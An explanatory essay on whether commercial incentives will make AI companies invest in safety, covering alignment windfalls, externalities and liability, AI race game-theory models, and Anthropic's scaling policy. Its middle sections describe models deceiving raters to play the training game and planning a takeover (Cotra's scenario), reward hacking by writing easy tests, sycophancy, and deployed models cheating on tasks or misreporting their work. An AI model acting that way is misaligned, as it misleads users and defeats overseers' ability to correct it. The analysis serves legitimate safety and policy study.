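How much safety work a company will do for profit depends on the "alignment tax", which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that comes with making an AI system safe. The tax is sometimes negative, as with an "alignment windfall", which is safety work that also makes the company money, usually within a year or so.

The standard example of a windfall is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they rate highly. The method costs money, but it turned language models that only continued a piece of text into assistants that answer questions and refuse some harmful requests. Companies adopted it though no law required them to.

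Other safety measures clearly make AI slower or more expensive to run. Shah says outside researchers who want companies to adopt their methods should measure how much computing power each method needs and how long it delays the answer. He says a method that runs many extra steps before the user sees a response is probably a "nonstarter".

A technique from Shah's own group shows that the same work can be both. It addresses reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the job. Suppose a model must write tests for a program and then write the program. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward for passing the tests also reinforces whatever the model did earlier, so the model can learn to write tests that are easy to pass. Shah's group rewards each step separately. An overseer judges how good the tests look and how good the program looks, and the reward for the program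 doesn't reinforce how the model wrote the tests. The model then gains nothing by writing easy tests, even if the overseer would never have spotted the trick.

However, the overseer will also mark down a brilliant step that it doesn't understand. A Go program trained this way by human judges could not have learned winning moves that looked bad to them. Shah accepts that stopping the hacks means giving up some competitiveness. But he guesses that with current models the method would improve performance overall, because a model learns more from a judgment on each step than from a single score at the end. He says he is speculating, and the method would also need much more human labor.

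If he is right, the method benefits a company commercially while models are weaker than their overseers, but becomes a commercial burden once they are stronger. This weakens the incentive argument, because a company would lose its commercial reason to use the method at about the time the danger became serious.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who co-authored the growth model with the single planner, thinks the windfall from solving alignment could be enormous. In *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023), he argues that people who care only about winning should invest far more in alignment, because being unable to align AGI may well be what stops them from deploying it.

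He gives two reasons. The first is that society will react. In February 2020 he despaired that nobody was paying attention to Covid-19, and a few weeks later America was in lockdown. He expects something similar as AGI approaches, with pressure from journalists, employees, boards and national security officials. He doubts that anyone would let a company deploy a system widely believed to have a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity. The second reason is that businesses across the economy won't be able to use a future model if its maker can't ensure that it obeys the law. Current methods rely on people checking the work, and nobody can reliably check 100,000 lines of code that are too complicated to understand.

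The argument about obeying the law is a good but limited one about customers. The argument about society's reaction relies on the political version of the objection. A company will expect to need proof of safety only if it expects somebody to demand it, so a reader who doubts that governments will act can't treat this incentive as independent reassurance. Aschenbrenner himself expects the reaction to be a "dumpster-fire" and says it might be totally ineffectual.

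He also wrote the essay because companies were not doing what he thought their interests required. In his view, they were not on track to align superhuman systems, and their plans relied on improvising when the time came. Either they had not seen the windfall or they did not believe in it. A footnote adds that if alignment methods become a competitive advantage, companies may keep them secret, which would make their rivals' systems less safe.

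### Harm that falls on other people

Grace's concession about harms to others involves what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who decide to impose it. For example, a factory saves money by dumping waste in a river, and the towns downstream have to deal with the pollution.

Consider an invented case. An AI company can spend $5 billion on safety work that would cut the chance of a $100 trillion disaster from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The company is worth $500 billion, so its owners can lose at most that much. Anyone who cares only about expected losses should pay for the work if

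C < Δp × L,

where C is the cost of the work, Δp is the reduction in the chance of disaster (here 0.9 percentage points) and L is the loss if the disaster happens.

| Whose losses count | Loss in a disaster | Expected gain from the work | Worth $5 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | $100 trillion | $900 billion | Yes |
| The owners' | $500 billion | $4.5 billion | No |
| The owners' and the employees' | $550 billion | $4.95 billion | No |

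The company declines to spend $5 billion on something worth $900 billion to the world because its owners have 200 times less to lose than society does. It could make this choice even if nobody there were reckless or mistaken about the risk.

In this example the company falls only $0.5 billion short, so it would go ahead if the safety work also improved the product enough to bring in another $1 billion. If the work cost $50 billion, it would still be a bargain for society, but the company would need it to bring in more than $45 billion extra.

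The last row of the table takes into account Shah's point that developers would die too. It assumes the company has 5,000 employees who each value survival at $10 million, which adds $50 billion to the loss. The decision stays the same because, although each developer has as much to lose as anyone else, developers are only a few thousand people out of eight billion.

Real developers are not this selfish. Many have families, and some went into the field because they worry about extinction. A founder who gives the rest of humanity even 1 percent of the weight she gives her own company would count another $1 trillion in losses, which would easily justify paying for the work. But developers also stand to gain money, fame and perhaps a longer life if the technology succeeds, and some believe that a rival would take the risk anyway. Fear of death is a good reason to expect companies to avoid an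 obvious disaster, but a much weaker reason to expect them to avoid a 1 percent risk that they can tell themselves is smaller.

### Can liability or insurance close the gap?

The usual legal remedy for an externality is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it. Liability works well for accidents whose damages a company can afford. Suppose an AI accident would cost outsiders $20 billion but cost the company only $1 billion in lost sales, and that $50 million of safety work would again cut the chance of an accident from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Without liability, the work is worth only $9 million to the company, so the company won't fund it. Full liability raises that value to $189 million, which is enough to justify the expense.

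Liability adds no incentive in the $100 trillion case, because the company already loses everything it has and a court can't collect the other $99.5 trillion, or anything at all after an extinction. Liability could still help indirectly if the measures that prevent a $20 billion accident also prevent much larger ones, which depends on whether small and large accidents have the same causes.

Some legal scholars have suggested charging companies for near misses. Suppose an incident did $1 billion of damage and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming the $100 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $10 billion, and a court could add that to the damages while the company still existed to pay them. But the court would need to know that the chance was 1 in 10,000. If it were 1 in 10 million, the extra charge should be $10 million, and expert witnesses could easily disagree about the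 chance by a factor of 1,000.

Insurance has similar limits. If the law required AI companies to buy insurance, insurers would have a reason to inspect them and charge the careless ones more. But an insurer can also go bankrupt, so policies cap payouts. Insurers set prices largely from past claims, and nobody has ever filed a claim for an AI catastrophe. Compulsory insurance could reduce the risk of moderate accidents, where liability already works best.

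The law in 2025 and 2026 fell far short of even this. The European Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. In the United States, several proposals appeared within four weeks in autumn 2026.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). The senators behind this push argued that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They evidently thought the market supplied too little. A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third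 parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Externalities fall on third parties, who, unlike customers, can't negotiate a contract or take their money elsewhere.

Another Senate plan relied less on making companies pay for harm afterward. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would let the government block a model and would override state AI laws. This design is more promising for a catastrophe because it does not depend on what the company can pay. However, officials would have to be able to recognize an unsafe model, which may be as hard for them as it is for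 customers.

### Faults that customers can't see

Buyers can punish a fault only if they know about it. In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), the researcher Ajeya Cotra illustrates this problem with a story about a company called Magma, which trains a model called Alex to do scientific research, partly by having people rate its work. Alex learns that it is in training and how its raters think. The raters sometimes make mistakes, so complete honesty does not earn the highest score. Alex scores best by always looking honest and helpful and deceiving the raters when they won't notice. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

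Alex would be an excellent product. Magma's ordinary safety work would remove the faults that put customers off, such as prejudiced remarks or a habit of deleting a client's code. Cotra argues that this work could be enough to make a model "commercially and politically viable" without reducing the risk of a takeover. Once many copies of Alex were running much of the world's research, and people could no longer follow their work, seizing control would earn more reward than continuing to please the raters.

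She concludes that a takeover would be more likely than not, given three assumptions: this kind of training produces very powerful systems, companies race ahead, and they take only the obvious precautions. She adopted the last two assumptions to see what would follow, and did not claim they were true. So her argument is compatible with a good outcome if companies take the danger seriously. But it does imply that we can't rely on commercial pressure alone, since the customers in her story are satisfied until the end.

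Cotra also disputes the premise that developers would fix the cause. Suppose Magma catches Alex trying to get around its security. The easiest response is to give that behavior a large negative score and train it away. Detectable bad behavior would become much rarer, leaving the company with fewer warning signs, but the training would also have taught Alex to wait until nobody could punish it.

Outsiders would have trouble telling this apart from success. If engineers find fewer faults each year, the model may be getting safer or just better at passing tests. Cotra expects optimists and pessimists to keep citing the same results for years. Magma itself would not know whether its model was safe, unlike sellers in the used-car market, a standard economics example of hidden quality, who know which cars are bad.

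Companies have successfully hidden faults they knew about. Yudkowsky and Soares give two examples in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, another page of their book's supplement. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Flaws in a flight control system caused two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners to crash in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Yudkowsky and Soares write that management knew about the flaws and played them down. Both companies paid heavily but are still among the largest in their industries.

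Volkswagen is the closer parallel to Alex. Its software detected when a car was being officially tested and cut emissions only then. The extra pollution did not bother drivers, so they had no reason to complain. The fraud became known after independent researchers measured the exhaust of cars on the road.

Boeing is a harder case for the incentive argument, because its customers, the airlines, had strong reasons to avoid planes that crash. Boeing still sold them the faulty aircraft. The first crash showed the danger, but the response was too slow to prevent a second, and the aircraft kept flying for the more than four months between them.

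Two scandals don't show how often this happens, and Yudkowsky and Soares chose them because they went badly. Commercial flying is very safe, partly because a crash is so bad for business. But the industry also has regulators, independent crash investigators and a century of accidents to learn from, and it still took two crashes to ground the plane.

Shah replies to stories like Cotra's that deception would show up early. In 2019 he said that if AI ever caused extinction, it would almost certainly have deceived people first, and that he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier system doing so. A system just learning to deceive should be bad at it, so somebody would notice that it had withheld information and would want to know why.

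By the 2026 interview he had qualified his view. He granted that an AI might do nothing suspicious until it had the power to succeed, and that safety methods have to work against this strategy. But he thought that well before then, developers could study the underlying difficulties, such as how to supervise work that people can't follow.

Shah also had a technical reason to expect warning. Leading models write out their reasoning before they answer. In a transformer, the standard design, information passes through a fixed number of layers and can return to an earlier layer only through the text the model writes. The model therefore can't reason at length without leaving some of its reasoning in that text, where people can read it. Companies have a financial reason to keep this safer design, because it lets their chips do most of the training in parallel. He estimated that reading a model's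 reasoning would remain useful for about another four or five years, and he expected it to stop working eventually.

This gives developers a real chance of seeing deception early, at least for a few years, but it does less to answer Cotra's point about what they do next. Shah expects them to investigate the cause, while Cotra expects the company to train the behavior away and carry on. In 2019 Shah said that historical case studies could change his mind about whether researchers would fix problems by default, and the record of Volkswagen and Boeing should count as some evidence that they wouldn't.

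Outside inspection might help buyers reward safety they can't see. Very few people could check a technical argument that a model is aligned, but a customer could rely on an inspector, as airline passengers do. Shah favors independent auditors with deep access to the companies, like the central bank staff who monitor large banks. He also likes AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that Zach Stein-Perlman runs by himself, part-time. If companies came to accept such a scorecard, they might compete for the highest score. Shah wasn't sure that AI Lab Watch was useful yet.

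### What happened with real products

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT at the time. Users complained that the new version flattered them and supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). The company finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

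This is a good example of the incentive argument. A model behaved in a way its developer did not intend, the public noticed, and the company corrected it within days. OpenAI then looked for the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Among other changes, the company had begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

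The same account shows how commercial signals contributed to the fault. Before the release, a small group of users tried the update and liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery, so its managers had to choose between the two reactions, and they went with the users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. Until then it had used its tests for deception mostly to track progress.

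So customers in this case did not reliably prefer the model that served them better, because they liked being flattered, at least for a few days. The fault was also easy to see, since it appeared in ordinary conversations with a huge number of people. A model that behaved well with everyone while waiting for an opportunity to misbehave would have produced no complaints.

Shah's description of Google DeepMind helps explain why a company that wants to fix a problem may still be slow. A new model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as speed, safety and skill in many languages, and a change that improves one can unexpectedly damage another. The company cares about safety, he says, but it can make only a few improvements at a time. He advises outsiders to think of it as "apathetic" and to show exactly why a proposed measure won't harm anything else. His own team can only advise,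 so if it recommends against a launch and Pichai disagrees, Pichai's decision stands.

Customers have also put up with dishonest models. In 2025 several companies sold models, including OpenAI's o3, that were known to cheat on tasks or misreport their work. Many users complained but kept using these models because they were more capable. At least one commentator who worries about AI risk admitted switching to them. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many customers left for a more honest model, so the evidence is anecdotal.

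A customer who stays with an assistant that sometimes lies may be making a sensible choice. Suppose one assistant finishes 60 tasks out of 100 and admits that it failed at the rest. Another finishes 75 and falsely claims to have finished 5 more. If a finished task is worth $10 and a false claim costs $20 to catch and repair, the honest assistant is worth $600 and the dishonest one $650. The honest one is worth more only if a false claim costs more than $30. Customers will therefore push a developer to reduce the lies that cost them a lot and tolerate those that cost them little. They have no reason to pay a developer to remove lies they never discover.

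## Why competitors may cut safety when none of them wants a disaster

A company with no rivals may still skimp on safety, because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Competition adds another reason. A company that holds a model back for six months of testing loses six months of sales, and it may lose the market if a competitor launches in the meantime. Theories of AI races are attempts to work out how strong this pressure is. In these theories, companies can make a disaster more likely even if all of them dread one and none is wicked or foolish.

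### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known mathematical model of why competitors may cut safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

1. Each team has a capability, *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
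3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.

Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the hostility between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

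The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Suppose there are *n* teams and one of them trims its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams keep trimming until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

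s = μ / (e × n).

With two fully hostile teams and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the risk is 80 percent. No team has misjudged the danger, and each has chosen the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose.

A larger μ makes the race safer, because talent then decides more of the outcome and a team gains less by skimping. At μ = 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

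| Teams and hostility | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the risk here, and greater hostility between them never reduces it. Surprisingly, the risk also rises when teams know each other's capabilities. The leader can then see how close the runner-up is, and it cuts safety just enough that the runner-up would no longer find it worth the risk to overtake. If the leader is ahead by Δ and the level of hostility is *e*, it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*. A leader who is 0.3 ahead of a fully hostile rival (*e* = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. Teams that don't know each other's capabilities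 can't tell when the race is close, so they can't adjust their safety in this way.

The rule that more competitors mean more risk has an exception. If each team knows only its own strength, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. At μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five. But more recent work mostly supports the rule. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources toward speed and makes any AGI they build more dangerous.

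Two assumptions in *Racing to the Precipice* make its conclusions more pessimistic than they might otherwise be. Each team chooses only once, so no team can slow down in response to a rival that does. The model also gives a disaster a payoff of 0, the same as total defeat by a hated rival, so no team can consider extinction worse than that defeat. People who expect companies to hold back usually assume extinction would be much worse.

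### One race, three games

Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each must decide whether to be careful or to rush. If both are careful, each wins half the time and the risk of disaster is 2 percent. If only one rushes, it wins 80 percent of the time and the risk is 15 percent. If both rush, each again wins half the time, but the risk is 25 percent. The numbers are invented. A company's expected payoff is

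(1 − risk) × chance of winning × 100 − risk × L,

where *L* is what the company loses in a disaster. So a company that rushes past a careful rival gets 0.85 × 80 − 0.15*L*, and one that stays careful alongside a careful rival gets 0.98 × 50 − 0.02*L*.

| *L* | Both careful | Rushing against a careful rival | Careful against a rival who rushes | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 | 53 | 2 | 12.5 |
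| 180 | 45.4 | 41 | −10 | −7.5 |
| 500 | 39 | −7 | −58 | −87.5 |

At *L* = 100, a company does better by rushing whatever its rival does. It gets 53 instead of 47 if the rival is careful, and 12.5 instead of 2 if the rival also rushes. Both therefore rush and get 12.5 each, although they would get 47 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promising to be careful doesn't solve it, because each company would gain by breaking its promise even if it trusted the other to keep its own.

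At *L* = 180, each company prefers to do what it expects its rival to do, whether that is being careful or rushing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Two companies that trust each other can both be careful without anyone forcing them, but two that don't will race to a result they both hate. With these risks, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when *L* reaches about 146. Above 205, as at *L* = 500, care is the better choice whatever the rival does.

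All three rows describe a race, so calling AI development a race isn't enough to show that companies will cut corners. Whether they do depends on how likely they think a disaster is and how much of the loss they count as their own.

It also depends on whether a second company that rushes adds to the danger. In the example it adds 10 percentage points. Suppose it added nothing, and the risk stayed at 15 percent. A company facing a rival that rushes would then get 17 − 0.15*L* by being careful and 42.5 − 0.15*L* by rushing. The expected loss is the same either way, so the company rushes however terrible the disaster would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that because winner and loser would suffer the catastrophe alike, players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is".

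Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, make the same assumption about two countries but reach a milder conclusion. Their countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

Here *A* is the value of getting AGI first, *B* the value of getting it second, *x* the chance that a cautious country beats one that rushes, and *c* the harm to both countries if either rushes. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, the left side is 24. Two countries that put the harm below 24 will both rush. If they put it higher, they are in an assurance game, where both being cautious and both rushing are stable outcomes. Both rushing is stable even if the harm is enormous, because a country can't reduce the danger by holding back once the other has rushed.

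The bleaker models are more accurate if the danger comes mainly from whichever system is ahead. But if every competitor that rushes adds to the danger, for example because more companies are running half-tested systems, then a company with enough to lose has a reason to stay careful even when its competitors don't.

### Grace's case that restraint is ordinary

Katja Grace thinks people are too quick to compare AI development to an arms race. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace imagines two players, each of whom can take 10 units from the other by building AI alone. Building uses up 1 unit, and if either or both build, there is a 50 percent chance that everything is destroyed. The expected value of building alone is −1, so each player should copy the other, as in the assurance game. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), Grace adds that an arms race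 at least has a human winner, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI.

Grace also built a spreadsheet model in which one player's safety work partly protects the other. In one version, the rival puts everything into speed, and a player who puts everything into safety gives up any chance of winning. Unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, plus another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The player's best move is still to put everything into safety, because half of that work carries over to the rival's AI, and a rival winning with some safety is better than the player winning with none. Grace doesn't think much of these models, but she thinks they are better than the intuitions behind racing. *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, assumes that the losers' safety work helps nobody.

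Her other argument is that people can resist a profitable technology, since they have slowed down or left alone many of them for reasons of safety or ethics. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even without an explicit international agreement against it, and a Chinese researcher who edited babies' genes went to prison. Biologists working on recombinant DNA organized their own moratorium and then adopted guidelines that prohibited some experiments. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also lists nuclear power, fracking and geoengineering.

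The list is good evidence that economic value alone doesn't make a technology unstoppable, but weaker evidence about a race in which the winner gains a decisive advantage. A country that allows cloning gains no power over one that forbids it, and a company that is late with a strep vaccine can still sell it. Nuclear weapons, which Grace also lists, are the closest match, though she wonders whether they are simply not very useful. The world has limited their spread, but nine countries have them. In several of her cases a government imposed the restraint, so those cases give more reason to hope that governments will act than that companies will hold back on their own.

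Grace doesn't think restraint always needs a treaty. She points out that nearly everyone avoids eating sand because it is in almost nobody's interest and people know this. If building advanced AI were clearly bad for whoever built it, spreading accurate information might be enough to deter most people. She concedes that somebody would still have to deal with irrational people and people with unusual values.

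### One optimist may be enough

That concession matters because the competitor who believes least in the danger may lead the others to rush too. When *L* = 180, two companies that agree about the risks can both be careful. But if one of them thinks every risk is half as large, it will rush whatever its rival does. By its own estimate, it gets 60.5 by rushing and 47.7 by being careful if its rival is careful. If its rival rushes, it gets 21.25 by rushing and 5 by being careful. The other company's view of the risks hasn't changed, but against a rival who rushes it gets −7.5 by rushing and −10 by being careful, so it rushes as well. If its view is right, the chance of disaster has risen from 2 percent to 25 percent.

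A company with more at stake may refuse to cut safety, but a rival can still endanger everyone. At *L* = 500, a company that thinks the risks are a fifth of their true size will rush while its rival stays careful, and everybody faces a 15 percent risk of disaster.

The more companies there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be optimistic enough about safety to rush. If each has a 10 percent chance of being that optimistic, the chance that at least one will rush is 19 percent with two companies, 41 percent with five and 65 percent with ten. These figures assume that companies form their opinions independently. In fact they read the same research and hire each other's staff, which lowers the chance that at least one will rush. But people who think AI is safe are also more likely to start an AI company, which raises it.

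The most optimistic company can set the pace for the others, however, only if it can keep up with them. The researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that companies partly reason "If we don't do it, somebody else will." He thought their leaders were scared of what they were building and wanted something to defuse the race, but generally believed that nothing could. He thinks they are wrong, because nobody could continue at anything like the current pace without huge numbers of chips and the energy to run them. If he is right, a government that can cut off the most optimistic company's chips or energy doesn't have to persuade it to slow down.

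### When competitors can watch each other

Real companies can also change speed when a rival does. After the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace in autumn 2026, the economists Fudenberg and Koh asked in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) whether profit-seeking firms could slow down without a government. In their model, two firms each choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety, which includes alignment research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed, *g*, between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits.

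A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, λ, which summarizes how dangerous racing is.

| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing, but not pacing |
| λ between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

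"Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety does. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between these cutoffs, the firms are in something like the assurance game, since both would earn more if both paced, but neither can make that happen alone.

Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more by racing, so they aren't trapped. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the harm from a disaster, so a danger too small to restrain the firms could still be dreadful for everybody else. They note that firms would pace more readily if they took some of society's losses into account. Faster progress on safety also helps. If the hazard is constant, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms that keep to the pace of safety then give up less growth.

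Secrecy makes restraint harder. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a firm could race in private and reveal its lead only when it was too late for rivals to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay between building a model and revealing it is short enough. They suggest having outside evaluators work inside the companies and track unreleased models, as the nonprofit METR might. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes that a firm that stops can't start again. It finds that when the danger is high, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does, and that firms end up in a war of attrition if they can't observe each other well.

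The two models differ on whether information is dangerous because they concern different kinds of information and different kinds of race. In a race with a single choice, a team that learns its rival is close can only gamble. In a race that goes on for years, a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, and the rival knows this, so it has less to gain by speeding up. AI development is much more like the long race, at least until someone is about to finish.

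Abraham and colleagues show why companies could become less cautious as AGI gets closer. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, caution can last if it earns more than rushing in the rounds before AGI arrives, for example because customers prefer the safer product. With the earlier gap of 24 and a shared cost of 10, caution has to earn about 1.6 more per round than rushing if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and 14 more if the chance is 50 percent. A commercial reason to be careful that works well today might therefore fail when companies think AGI is close.

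### Races between states

Governments have more ways than companies to hide what they are doing, and more to fear from losing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument that a treaty would be unstable because a country a few months behind might stay behind forever. It also quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that nobody can deter a country that builds an aligned AI in secret, so states will race unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. The essay replies that a mutual pause is stable once that chance exceeds W / (W + D), where *W* is the gain from winning and *D* is the loss from doom. This threshold is 50 percent only if doom is as bad as victory is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent. One reader objected that *W* could be very large for a leader who hopes AI will save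 him from dying of old age.

A stable pause still requires trust between rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a state that races runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, its formulas make a mutual pause stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. But a state would pause while its rival raced only if the catastrophe were about 8.9 times as bad. Between those figures, each state must be able to check that the other has paused, so Abraham and colleagues think cooperation needs robust verification. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the laggard races, since a gamble is the laggard's best hope of catching up, even if it isn't optimistic about the risk.

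Military advantage is the usual reason for thinking states must race, but it also makes racing more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it raises the risk of war between great powers as well as the risk of losing control. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. Racing then adds risk and may not give the country the advantage it hoped for.

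### How people behave in a race

All these models assume that the players weigh risks and rewards correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people choose by pairing participants in a race. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The main analysis includes 338 participants.

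An unsafe choice also earned 1.4 points more per round than a safe one, whatever the rival did, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game to test language models. But players who won or tied risked a setback if they had made unsafe choices. The risk was proportional to the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. A player in the 60 percent group who chose the unsafe option half the time ran a 30 percent risk.

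Fernández Domingos and Han had expected a higher maximum risk to make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. People's general taste for risk didn't predict their choices either. The state of the race did. When a player was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just made one. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead.

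The findings about rivals and position came from exploratory analysis, after the planned tests had failed, so they need repeating. In the game, a setback hit only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm everyone. People might be more careful with a shared danger, or less careful, since they would bear only part of the harm. Still, the result suggests that better evidence of danger may not be enough to slow a race. A company that hears its rival is six months ahead may cut its testing even though nobody there has changed their mind about the risk.

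## What AI companies have done when safety and speed conflicted

In September 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from an AI company. A safety framework is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, the company had to have stricter safeguards ready or pause.

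The incentive argument holds that customers reward careful companies, so keeping such a promise should cost Anthropic little. If careful companies instead lose business to rivals, Anthropic should want to weaken the promise as the safeguards become more expensive. Over two and a half years, the company kept the part it could afford and withdrew the promise to pause.

### The safeguards Anthropic could afford

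In May 2025 Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, which it calls ASL-3. They include classifiers, AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic (2026) later said its 2023 safety policy had pushed it to develop these safeguards, and that it had done so at reasonable cost. Within months of that policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies later added similar classifiers. Eleven other companies now have such a framework, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund of GovAI, which studies AI governance.

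This is consistent with commercial caution, because almost no paying customer wants help making a pathogen, and a company that blocks such requests loses few sales and lowers its risk of a scandal. But Anthropic also narrowed the security standard in the same month it was activated, and stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders who might steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It argued that the risk came mainly from large numbers of outside users, and that the few employees capable of such a theft added little to it.

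Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. In 2023 a footnote allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct them.

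### What changed in February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite that dropped the promise to pause. The company kept all its existing safeguards but changed what it would do about more capable models.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready at a danger threshold | Pause, with the exception for careless rivals | No promise to pause |
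| Security against thieves backed by a state | Required for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI able to do an entry-level researcher's work | Written case that the risks are acceptable | No such case required |
| Safety goals | Broad standards for later models, mostly undefined | A public "Roadmap" of specific goals, which are not binding |
| Risk assessment | Reports on individual models | A report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |

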